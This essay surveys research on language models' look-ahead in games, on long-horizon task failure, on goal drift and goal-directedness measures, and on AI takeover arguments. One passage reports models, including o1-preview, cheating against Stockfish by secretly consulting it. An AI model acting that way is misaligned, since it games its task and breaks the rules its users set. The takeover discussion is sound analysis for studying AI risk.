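$$V(s)=\begin{cases}h(s)&\text{if the tree stops at } s\\ \max_{s'}V(s')&\text{if the language model is to move}\\ \min_{s'}V(s')&\text{if the opponent is to move,}\end{cases}$$

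where $s'$ stands for the positions that follow $s$ in the tree. The myopic model scores each candidate by the position right after it, $V(s_i)=h(s_i)$, and ignores the rest of the tree. The discount model mixes the two. When the opponent is to move, it uses

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min_{s'}V(s'),$$

with the maximum in place of the minimum when the language model is to move. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the myopic model and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree model. In OpenAI Five, $\gamma$ reduced the weight of later rewards. Here it sets how much weight the player gives to what it found by looking ahead.

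Each rule then predicts a probability for every candidate, proportional to $e^{V(s_i)}$.

Suppose a model considers two moves. "Build" makes three in a row and scores 3. The opponent can then block the line and create a double threat, which lowers the score to −4, or play elsewhere, which raises it to 5. "Block" stops the opponent's line and scores 1, and the two possible replies lead to scores of 0 and 2.

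| Rule | Value of build | Value of block | Chance of choosing build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −4 | 0 | 2% |
| Discount, γ = 0.44 | −0.08 | 0.56 | 35% |
| Discount, γ = 0.21 | 1.53 | 0.79 | 68% |
| Myopic | 3 | 1 | 88% |

If the language model plays build here, the myopic model predicts its choice far better than the full-tree model does, even though the language model wrote down the reply that refutes the move.

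Chen and colleagues fitted the myopic and full-tree models to 13 of the 14 entrants, leaving out one that had produced too few usable trees. The myopic model fitted better for all 13. When only one of the two models predicted a move correctly, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. In people, by contrast, the model with search had predicted moves better than a myopic one.

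The researchers repeated the comparison with a more general evaluation function, in case the patterns taken from the human study had favoured the myopic model. The best value of $\gamma$ was 0 for ten entrants. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, so these three seemed to use some of their look-ahead. Even at 0.44, a position on the third ply gets a weight of only 0.44², or 19%.

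A myopic player in this sense still plays towards a later win. Its evaluation function rewards two or three in a row because they may become four, but the player doesn't check whether the opponent can block the line.

The uneven shape of the trees may have put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. If a language model writes no replies to a candidate move, the rule scores the position before the opponent has moved. If it writes one reply, the rule scores the position after that reply, which will often be worse for the model. The rule may therefore mark down the moves that a model examined most closely, probably including many that it went on to play. Chen and colleagues checked that their method could tell the two rules apart in simulated choices, and it succeeded for 12 of the 13 entrants, but that test assumes that one of the two rules is correct.

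### Deleting parts of the reasoning

The second test needs no evaluation function. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace with the candidate move it discussed and the number of plies ahead it covered. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, returned the rest to the model that had written them, and had that model choose a move again with almost no room for new reasoning. They always deleted the paragraphs announcing the decision so that the model could not just repeat it.

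They ran the test on three models. The results for one of them, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, were:

| Deleted, besides the announced decision | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 2.1% |
| The longest discussion of a move it had not chosen | 1.2% |
| The whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs about the first ply only | 4.1% |
| The same, but keeping deeper paragraphs as well | 3.7% |

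Across the three models, deleting the whole discussion of the chosen move changed which move the model played on 32 to 60% of turns. Restoring the paragraphs about the first ply reduced this to below 5% of turns, and also restoring those about deeper plies made almost no difference.

The written reasoning therefore affects the move, at least on many turns. But Qwen still chose the same move about two-thirds of the time when all discussion of that move was removed from its reasoning. It may have relied on the remaining text, which often began with a scan of the board for threats, or worked the move out again within the network.

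The test is less conclusive about deeper look-ahead. Suppose a model works through three plies and then writes, in a new paragraph, that the candidate move looks strong. That paragraph names only the first move, so the researchers count it as first-ply text and restore it. The model can then choose correctly from that assessment without seeing the calculation behind it. The result does show that the model doesn't need to reread the deeper lines when it makes its final choice.

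Changing the deeper lines would be a stronger test than deleting them. Researchers could rewrite a line so that the opponent wins at the end, remove any verdict, and check whether the model still plays the move. Timm Deeg tested the chess computer's knight sacrifice in a similar way.

### Why a model might ignore its own look-ahead

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be partly true. A model may be unable to carry values back through a tree when the relevant positions are scattered across a long text. It may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of applying minimax. Or it may be sensible for the model to ignore predictions that are often wrong.

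*LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. Kang and colleagues trained a small language model to solve three kinds of puzzle by writing out a search, but it did not reliably beat a conventional search in which a language model scored each option without seeing the rest of the trace. Reasoning text usually signals a change of direction with a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", without naming the earlier position it returns to. When they trained the model to name that position at every step, it solved more puzzles with less searching. The puzzles had no opponent, so the experiments did not test minimax.

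The discount formula gives a way to judge the third explanation. Suppose a player's look-ahead is right with probability $\gamma$ at each ply and otherwise gives no information, leaving the immediate score unchanged. The formula then gives exactly the expected value of a move. In the example above, build and block are equally good when $\gamma$ is one third. If $\gamma$ is lower, the player should choose build, even after finding the reply that refutes it.

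By the same reasoning, a $\gamma$ of 0 makes sense only if the look-ahead is worthless, which seems too pessimistic. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on predicting the positions that follow from a game's rules. Three generally did well, although their performance fell as they predicted further ahead. This is a reason to trust the third ply less than the second, but not to ignore both. Predicting which move the opponent will choose is harder than predicting a move's effect on the board, but in four-in-a-row many replies are forced, because a player who doesn't block three in a row loses.

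### Models that do use look-ahead

Apparently no one has directly replicated the four-in-a-row study yet. Related work suggests that training strongly affects whether a language model acts on the lines it writes.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to play chess. One version was first trained on positions paired with the best move, and another on the best line of four to six plies, followed by the line's effect on the evaluation. Both were then trained with rewards for correct answers, and they ended up about equally strong. The version trained on single moves often chose a good move that did not follow from the reasoning it had written. In the version trained on lines, the reasoning and the move mostly agreed. Another language model judged this agreement, which does not show that the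 reasoning caused the choice of move.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues also wrote training texts that described an alpha-beta search in words, but these hurt performance. A small model trained on such texts soon predicted 71% of their tokens (short pieces of text) with near certainty. This was mostly because it had memorised the stock phrases, so a model can evidently learn to imitate descriptions of a search without learning to search.

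*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* reports that search significantly improved other language models' play in games that included chess, Connect Four and Hex. In one version, the model had learned to write out a search tree in its own text.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, did the backing-up during training instead. Their model, QUEEN, names three promising moves and analyses the position after each. A further step combines these analyses into one explanation of which move is best and why the others are worse. The model then trains on this explanation so that it learns to produce the conclusion directly. After seven rounds, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's rating in fast games on Lichess. A general language model might gain less, because QUEEN also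 receives the internal activations of a Leela network, and Stockfish checks its candidate moves during training. But QUEEN had access to Leela's network before the seven rounds too, so that access alone does not explain the improvement.

Evidence from models without such training is mixed. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* examined models' internal states during reasoning and found that the models mostly worked one step at a time. This concerns how far ahead a model plans its own text, which may differ from how far ahead it looks in a game. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), models played repeated games and had to work out the opponent's strategy. A model's belief about the opponent tended to change before its intended action did, and it settled on the action only about 98% of the way through its text, so the reasoning was not just a justification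 for a choice already made. Longer reasoning could still do harm. In 95% of the cases where a model misidentified an opponent that copied the model's previous move, it had reached the right answer earlier in the text and abandoned it.

### Memory or planning in chess

A language model can also play well without looking ahead if it has seen similar positions before. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested this in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* with three sets of 500 positions. The first set came from well-known openings, each reached at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, they played 20 random plies from the start and kept only positions missing from the database. For the third, they put random pieces on random squares.

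With little or no reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the well-known positions, 8.2% of the second set and 51.6% of the random arrangements. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17% and 72%. The rules are the same in all three sets, so a player that applied them step by step should not break them more often in strange positions. A player also has to know which moves are legal to look ahead reliably. Claude's figures partly reflect formatting, since nearly half of its illegal moves were answers that were not valid chess notation. The pattern also held, however, when the researchers scored a second notation.

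Move quality is weaker evidence, because the random positions are also harder. Even Leela's average loss per move rose from 0.04 pawns in the well-known positions to 0.54 in the random ones.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate cut its average loss by 77% in well-known positions, 85% in the second set and 65% in the random arrangements. Pleiss and colleagues point out that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning brought a smaller relative gain in unfamiliar positions, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. But the smaller gain may also reflect the length of the reasoning, since GPT-5 wrote about five times as much text for the random positions as for the well-known ones, and returns usually diminish as reasoning gets longer. A 65% reduction in positions that resemble nothing in the training data is also hard to explain by memory alone.

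Chess puzzles are also a poor test of planning. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a small network with 25 million parameters, only on positions and their best moves. It writes no reasoning, yet it solved 74.5% of 300 checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters trained on chess games and commentary, solved 16% at the first attempt. Telling ChessGPT how many moves the checkmate would take made no significant difference, although this should help a player that searches for the checkmate.

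Tang attributes such scores largely to pattern matching. A version of KinGPT trained on positions from Stockfish's games instead of puzzles found the best move only 2.2% of the time. This fits Tang's view, but that version also had about 240 times fewer positions to learn from. KinGPT's success shows that solving puzzles doesn't require written planning, but the network may still look ahead internally.

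In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe, where every position has a known result, by rewarding the best move. Accuracy rose from at most 8% to between 27% and 76%, depending on the model and the training. But when the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. This suggests that the models had not learned a general way to work out the consequences of a move, although even a perfect player might choose a different, equally good move on the changed board. In one model, training mainly strengthened the representation of information already in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed. Threats that a player must block remained weakly represented.

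These results go out of date quickly. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) reported a chess rating of only 758 for OpenAI's o3 at low effort, one of the stronger models among more than 50. By October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two rating scales differ, but the improvement is clearly large. Newer models have also replaced those in the four-in-a-row tournament, and they may make better use of their look-ahead.

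After a few moves, a chess game usually reaches a position that isn't in any recorded game, so a model needs more than memory of known games to earn a rating above 2000. The rating doesn't show whether the model calculates or recognises patterns. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 and found that explicit planning and faithful explanation were among the less explored topics. Outside researchers also can't run the deletion test on a model if its developer releases only summaries of its reasoning, as was the case for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini in the tournament.

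## Language models in long games of Risk and StarCraft II

In four-in-a-row, a language model can choose each move from the current board, even if it ignores its own look-ahead. In longer games, it also has to keep pursuing the same objective over hundreds or thousands of decisions, while recent events fill up the text it works from. It could look several moves ahead on every turn and still lose because its moves don't work together toward a win.

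### Plans that name the goal in Risk

In Risk, players place troops on a map of territories and attack their neighbours. Ekne (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, had four language models play 32 games against one another. A player won by controlling 65% of the territories, which would be 28 on the standard map of 42. On each turn, a model had 90 seconds to write a plan and another 90 to carry it out.

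Ekne then searched 946 saved plans for any mention of the final objective.

| Model | Wins | Plans naming the final objective | Turns with six or more conquests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20 | 58.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 0.4% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3.1% | 28.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 1.4% | 26.7% |

Gemini named the objective more often as it came closer to winning. It did so in 39.8% of plans when it held fewer than 10 territories, 69.9% when it held 10 to 19, and 100% when it held 20 or more. Across all four models, the average gain was 5.189 territories on turns whose plans named the objective and 4.080 on other turns.

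This is only a correlation, as Ekne acknowledges. If each model wrote a quarter of the plans, Gemini wrote over 90% of those that named the objective. The comparison is therefore mostly between Gemini and the other three, and Gemini may have gained more territory for some other reason. It named the objective most often when it already held a lot of territory, which probably makes further conquests easier. Among the other three, GPT-5.1 named the objective least often and won most often. These models may also have taken the objective into account without writing it in their plans.

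A second set of 32 games casts more doubt on the idea that Gemini owed its earlier lead to plans that named the objective. This time Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, carried out every plan. Claude's plans won ten games, Gemini's and GPT-5.5's eight each, and Kimi's six. If naming the objective had helped, Gemini's plans should have kept some of their advantage. But 32 games are too few to rule out a moderate advantage, and Gemini 3 Flash may have pursued the objective whether or not the plan named it. Adding a sentence about the objective to half of one model's plans would be a more direct test.

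### StarCraft II with a memory of won games

The Risk games were fairly short, with about 30 saved turns each, or seven or eight per player. StarCraft II, a real-time game of gathering resources, building bases and fighting, runs for thousands of time steps. Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, describe "strategic drift", in which a model's decisions make sense in the moment but do not form a consistent strategy. A model might save up for an air fleet, then spend the money on ground troops after a small raid and have too few of both. Wu and Hu think this happens because the model focuses on its latest observations and neglects the overall objective.

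Wu and Hu's program, EpicStar, gives a language model a memory of won games. A rule-based program first played 20 games against StarCraft II's built-in computer opponents. They stored 4,592 moments from five of its wins, recording the time, the situation and the action taken for each moment. In a new game, EpicStar looks up moments from the same point in the game and repeats the action from the most similar one. Every so often the language model suggests further actions, which EpicStar uses only when the memory supplies no action.

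They compared EpicStar with an earlier method that summarises recent observations for the model but has no memory of past games.

| Opponent level | Model | Win rate without memory | Win rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 57.5% |
| 5 | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 75% |
| 6 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.3% | 15% |

The gains in win rate are uncertain. EpicStar played 40 games at each level with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20 with GPT-4 Turbo, so the first difference amounts to a single game. Wu and Hu also took the earlier method's figures from its own paper instead of rerunning it under the same conditions. The reduction in computation is clearer. With GPT-4o-mini, EpicStar used about 75,000 tokens per game, compared with about 518,000 for the earlier method.

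Much of EpicStar's consistency probably came from the rule-based program. With GPT-4o-mini, EpicStar won 67.5% of games at level 5, and it still won 60% using only the stored games, without new suggestions from the model. The model's suggestions seemed to matter more at level 6, where EpicStar won 30% of games with them and 17.5% without. Wu and Hu did not measure drift, so the higher win rates do not show that memory reduced it. They ran these tests in early 2025 with models that are now several generations old.

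### Early choices that a model cannot undo

A short-sighted choice has more time to do damage in a long game. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using tasks with no opponent or randomness. A model answers a question by moving through a network of facts, choosing one link at a time. Every network contains a path to the answer, so a failure must come from the model's choices.

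The researchers included traps, which are links that look best at the time but lead away from the answer. They compared four ways of choosing:

| Method | Takes the trap at the first step | Recovers after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the link with the best immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Keep several paths with the best scores so far | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look a few steps ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
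| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE, the researchers' method, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates paths three steps long, uses the results to revise the values of the first links, takes one step and searches again. Ranking paths by their immediate scores led to early mistakes even when more paths were kept.

The researchers also chose the first link themselves. All the methods did about equally well when given the correct link, and all failed when given the trap. This is good evidence that the first choice caused most of the difference between the methods. Even FLARE failed to recover from about 70% of its first errors, so its main advantage was avoiding or postponing them.

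Wang, Wu and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning is not planning is too broad. Their step-by-step method picks the best immediate score by definition, while a model that reasons at length may compare consequences before it acts. In their own results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a model that reasoned step by step completed 61.3% of the tasks. Adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without a tree search. Training can apparently replace much of the explicit look-ahead, as it did for the chess transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

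### How errors add up over many steps

Even a player that rarely errs may fail at a long task. If a task has $N$ necessary steps and the player gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is

$$p^N.$$

With a 99% success rate per step, this is about 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. The same formula gives the number of steps $H$ that a player can complete with probability $s$:

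$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% chance of success, $H$ is 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in accuracy can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. But the paper found that models' accuracy changes over a long task, whereas the formula assumes it is constant.

Errors tend to cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering tasks, a model's next step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. At that rate, 0.7% of 100-step runs would have no errors if errors were independent, compared with nearly 5% when they cluster. Clustering also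 makes a run with one error likely to have more.

Part of this pattern may arise because hard tasks cause several mistakes in a row. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this objection, but also cites an experiment showing that mistakes can cause further mistakes. Adding wrong outputs to a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

The formula also leaves out recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simple model in which a run is sound, damaged or failed. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of becoming damaged, and a damaged run has a 5% chance of failing and some chance of being repaired. After 100 steps, 11% of runs have avoided failure if repair is impossible, 44% if a damaged run has a 10% chance of repair at each step, and 77% if it has a 50% chance. The rates are only illustrative, but the results show how much noticing and correcting mistakes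 can help. Real language models often don't recover. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, 69.5% of the runs with a mistake never went on to solve the task.

In a game, a player can also recover from a mistake when the opponent makes one. Many moves can be slightly inaccurate without changing the result, so $p^N$ would badly underestimate a strong player's chances if every inaccuracy counted as a failure.

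Some long runs go well until they suddenly collapse. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an experiment in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These collapses showed no clear link to the model running out of room for text. The survey treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption and finds no general theory that predicts when a run will collapse.

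### Task length in human hours

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert would need rather than by how long the model works on its own.

In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. These horizons are closer to the length of a game than to a player's search depth or discounting, and they do not measure how far ahead a model looks. A model might complete such a task in a thousand small steps, looking only one or two steps ahead each time, while a chess problem that takes an expert ten minutes may require looking 15 plies ahead.

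A 50% success rate is also too low for many purposes. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. If failures were independent and equally likely at every moment, a 50% time horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a 98% time horizon of about 47 minutes. The true figure could be quite different, since errors cluster and models sometimes recover.

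### When the goal itself changes

Goal drift is a shift in a player's behaviour away from the objective it was given and towards another one. A Risk player has drifted if it stops trying to reach 65% and just defends one continent. Attacking the wrong territory is an error rather than drift, since the player may still be trying to win.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured this in a simulated stock-trading game. The model's instructions were to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed it to choose companies with low emissions. The researchers calculated drift as

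$$\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{A-M}{T},$$

where $A$ is the money in stocks that serve the goal, $M$ the money in stocks that work against it, and $T$ the total budget. A score of 0 means complete adherence and 1 means complete drift.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the seven newer model versions showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder test, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. Ten steps after the switch, other models took over, and only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within the next ten steps. A model that keeps to its goal in its own run can therefore still pick up a different goal from the history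 of another model's run.

Some of this measured drift may be poor execution. Several models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. A model that inherits 60% of its budget in low-emission stocks and invests the other 40% for profit gets a drift score of 0.6, although every new investment serves the right goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the model to use its whole budget for the goal. GPT-5-mini also struggled when the instructions left out this requirement, so a high score can reflect unclear instructions as well as a change of goal.

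A model can also neglect part of its objective that it can still read. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, give the example of a shopping agent that sets a filter for new products and, many steps later, puts a refurbished one in the cart. Because the restriction was still in the agent's text, a larger memory would not prevent this kind of failure, although repeating the restriction before each purchase might. The same study tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on progressively longer tasks and found that success fell sharply beyond a certain length, which varied by type of task.

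### Keeping track of unfamiliar games

Models have improved very quickly at some long games. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games released in March 2026, a player receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is based on the square of the ratio between a human's number of actions and the model's, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%. The best model at release scored 0.37%.

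Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the November figure from ARC Prize, the benchmark's developer.

What a model keeps between steps greatly affects its score. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes, while a second setup also preserves its internal reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at low reasoning effort, the second setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the second setup. Many failures on the standard setup therefore seem to come from losing earlier work, but the scores do not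 show whether the model lost its goal, its plan or its understanding of the rules.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to separate some of these possibilities on ARC-AGI-3, using a system that stores the model's plan outside the model and shows it to the model during play. The model never abandoned the stored plan, but without that storage it departed from its plan at essentially every step where the comparison was possible, though it did not start aiming at the wrong objects.

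The result comes from one game, with only two usable runs without the stored plan, and the system never completed a level in any of its 52 runs. The comparison also partly guarantees the outcome, because in the runs without a stored plan, Arjmandi compared the model's actions with a plan that the full system would have made but the model never saw. A fairer test would be to show the model its plan once, remove it, and count the steps until the model stops following it.

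## Whether a short horizon means a short-range goal

Unlike a language model playing Risk, which can write that it has to control 65% of the territories, a chess engine can't put a goal into words. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether it has winning as a goal. Games also come up in a second dispute, about whether a system that plans or trains over short periods is limited to short-range aims.

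### Whether a chess engine tries to win

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, uses the chess engine Stockfish as its example of a goal-oriented system. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, nothing an opponent does can make Stockfish stop playing to win, and if the opponent blocks one plan, Stockfish finds another. MIRI calls behaviour goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, so the term doesn't imply that the engine has desires.

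The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* disputes this. It mainly argues that many objectives lead to the same legal chess moves and differ everywhere else. On the board, an engine that aims to choose the legal move most likely to win would play the same moves as one that aims to win by any available means, including threats. Training rewards only legal moves, so it doesn't push the engine toward the second aim, and the engine doesn't behave as if it had that aim. It doesn't protest when an opponent makes an illegal move, seek out more games or set bait for weak players. The attacker that beat KataGo did learn to set bait, but only because its training rewarded beating that one opponent, which fits the post's argument.

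A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that chess engines are safe instead because they can only output moves, and there are few enough of these that a person could check them all in advance. An engine would therefore be harmless whatever its goal was. MIRI had used chess only to show that a machine can pursue one goal throughout a long game. The post's author answered that narrow training matters more than a small number of outputs, and that even a language model trained to be very good at chess would not acquire a desire to win.

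Language models can do more than move pieces, so they offer a partial test. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports on a study in which models played against Stockfish. Some cheated, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which turned to Stockfish itself for help. For these models, the goal of winning extended beyond making legal moves. But they got that goal from their instructions, not from training on chess, so the result supports MIRI's worry about general systems without refuting the post's claim about chess training.

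The post also accepts that "trying to win" explains an engine's legal moves very well, which is usually true but fails in some positions. The chess computers of the 1980s gave away pawns to delay a loss beyond their search horizon, and networks playing without search moved aimlessly in won positions. In those cases, the score the program maximised predicted its moves better than the goal of winning did.

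### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this kind of comparison into a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system pursues a given goal with some degree of skill, and the other assumes that it chooses at random. In slightly simplified notation, it is

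$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid s_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

where $U$ is the goal, $\pi$ the system's actual behaviour, $D$ a decision, $s_D$ what the system observes when it makes that decision, and $|D|$ the number of options. The predicted behaviour $\pi'$ comes from a family with one member for each level of success at $U$. Each member is the most random behaviour that reaches its level, so it assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.

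Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction in the family gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 80%. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, as would any system measured against an outcome it cannot affect. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because reliable failure is as unlikely to be an accident as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

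Easy goals produce low scores. In one experiment, an agent on a grid of 40 squares had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the target from one square to several, the score of the best behaviour fell, because more kinds of behaviour would have reached the target. Similarly, a chess player who wins from a position where almost every move wins gives little evidence that they were trying to win.

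### Scoring a player that looks two plies ahead

Suppose a player always chooses the move with the best two-ply score and faces 100 positions, each with one winning move and one losing move. The two-ply score favours the winning move in 90 of them and the losing move in the other 10, which are traps like the free pawn that loses a queen. If we assume the player is trying to win, we can predict its moves with at most 90% confidence, which gives a score of 0.37 per decision. If we assume it is maximising its two-ply score, we predict every move and get 0.69. The evaluation function, a proxy for winning, therefore describes this player's goal better than winning does.

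If traps made up half the positions, the score for winning would fall to 0, although the player would be the same. A score applies only to the situations in which researchers observed the system, and a goal that predicts behaviour well there may predict it badly elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that changing the situation could help separate real goals from ones that merely happen to fit. Timm Deeg tested the chess computer's knight sacrifice in this way.

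The two-ply player's goal may lie more than two plies ahead. A move can affect the result of a game only through the positions that follow it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases a system must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate states as towards the final outcome. A player that aims at a win 40 moves away will therefore also appear to be aiming at certain positions five plies away, so a good fit to a near-term goal can't show that the player's aims stop there. That can be shown only in positions where the best move for the near-term goal differs from the best move for the final result.

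Nobody can compute the measure for a whole game of chess, because it requires estimating the value of every position under many levels of skill. A cruder version is practical, and it still judges hypotheses about a player by how well they predict its choices. Chen and colleagues did this when they tested whether a myopic model or a full-tree model better predicted language models' moves in four-in-a-row.

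### What such a score describes

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no measure of this kind can be objective, because such a measure only describes how well a formal model fits a system. One reason is that people can specify goals more or less finely. A tennis player might aim to win, to win by a certain margin or to win within a certain time, and most of the player's shots would fit all three. The same is true in chess, where a player trying to win and a player trying to win as quickly as possible would choose different moves mainly in positions that are already won.

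A second reason is that the measure treats everything except the agent as a fixed environment. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, two mice race for the same cheese, so each one's best move depends on what the other will do, as in chess. Researchers could build a particular opponent into the environment, but then the score would depend on that opponent. In a drawn position against a beginner, a player who sets crude traps might appear more intent on winning than an engine whose moves are calculated against the best reply.

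Some of their other objections are weaker. They point out that if there is no cheese on the grid, every behaviour is equally good at obtaining it, so every mouse would count as equally goal-directed. But all of these mice score 0, which we can read as no evidence of goal-directedness. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a probe could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned, from which they infer that networks do not directly encode goals. However, the probes read only raw weights, while research on Leela's look-ahead made progress by reading activations and then disturbing them.

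Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve within those abilities. By that standard, the two-ply player might be fully directed at winning, since it does as well as two plies of search allow. Whether it lacks the goal or only the ability then depends on which of its limits we count as limits of ability.

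Their main conclusion seems right for the dispute about chess engines. "Stockfish tries to win" and "Stockfish maximises a score" are both models of the same program, and each is useful in some situations. But the choice still has observable consequences, because the two models predict different moves in a trap and different behaviour if the engine could ever act outside the board.

### Whether AI's advantage shrinks with distance

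The second dispute concerns much longer periods than a game. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman classify winning a chess game and designing a bridge as short-term goals, and maximising a company's value over a decade as a long-term one. They argue against a scenario in which an AI with long-term goals takes control from humanity, because such an AI would have to outperform people helped by powerful AIs with short-term goals.

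Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage in processing information to shrink as plans get longer, because the world becomes less predictable further ahead. Similarly, a sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one for the next few days, but neither does much better than the seasonal average for a distant date. They add that Swedish chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average on army cognitive tests, while doctors scored 1.2 above. This is weak evidence, because companies also choose executives for other qualities, which would lower their average score even if intelligence helped them a great deal.

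Games support the first step of the argument. The Pandemic program, which could not predict the cards, did worse with long plans than with short ones.

A player can gain a large long-term advantage without making long-term forecasts. Suppose a contest has many independent rounds and the better player has a 55% chance of winning each one. That player wins the majority of 41 rounds about 74% of the time, and the majority of 401 rounds about 98% of the time. The advantage grows with the length of the contest even if neither player looks beyond the current round. The chess programs of the 1980s beat masters in roughly this way, by making fewer short-range mistakes.

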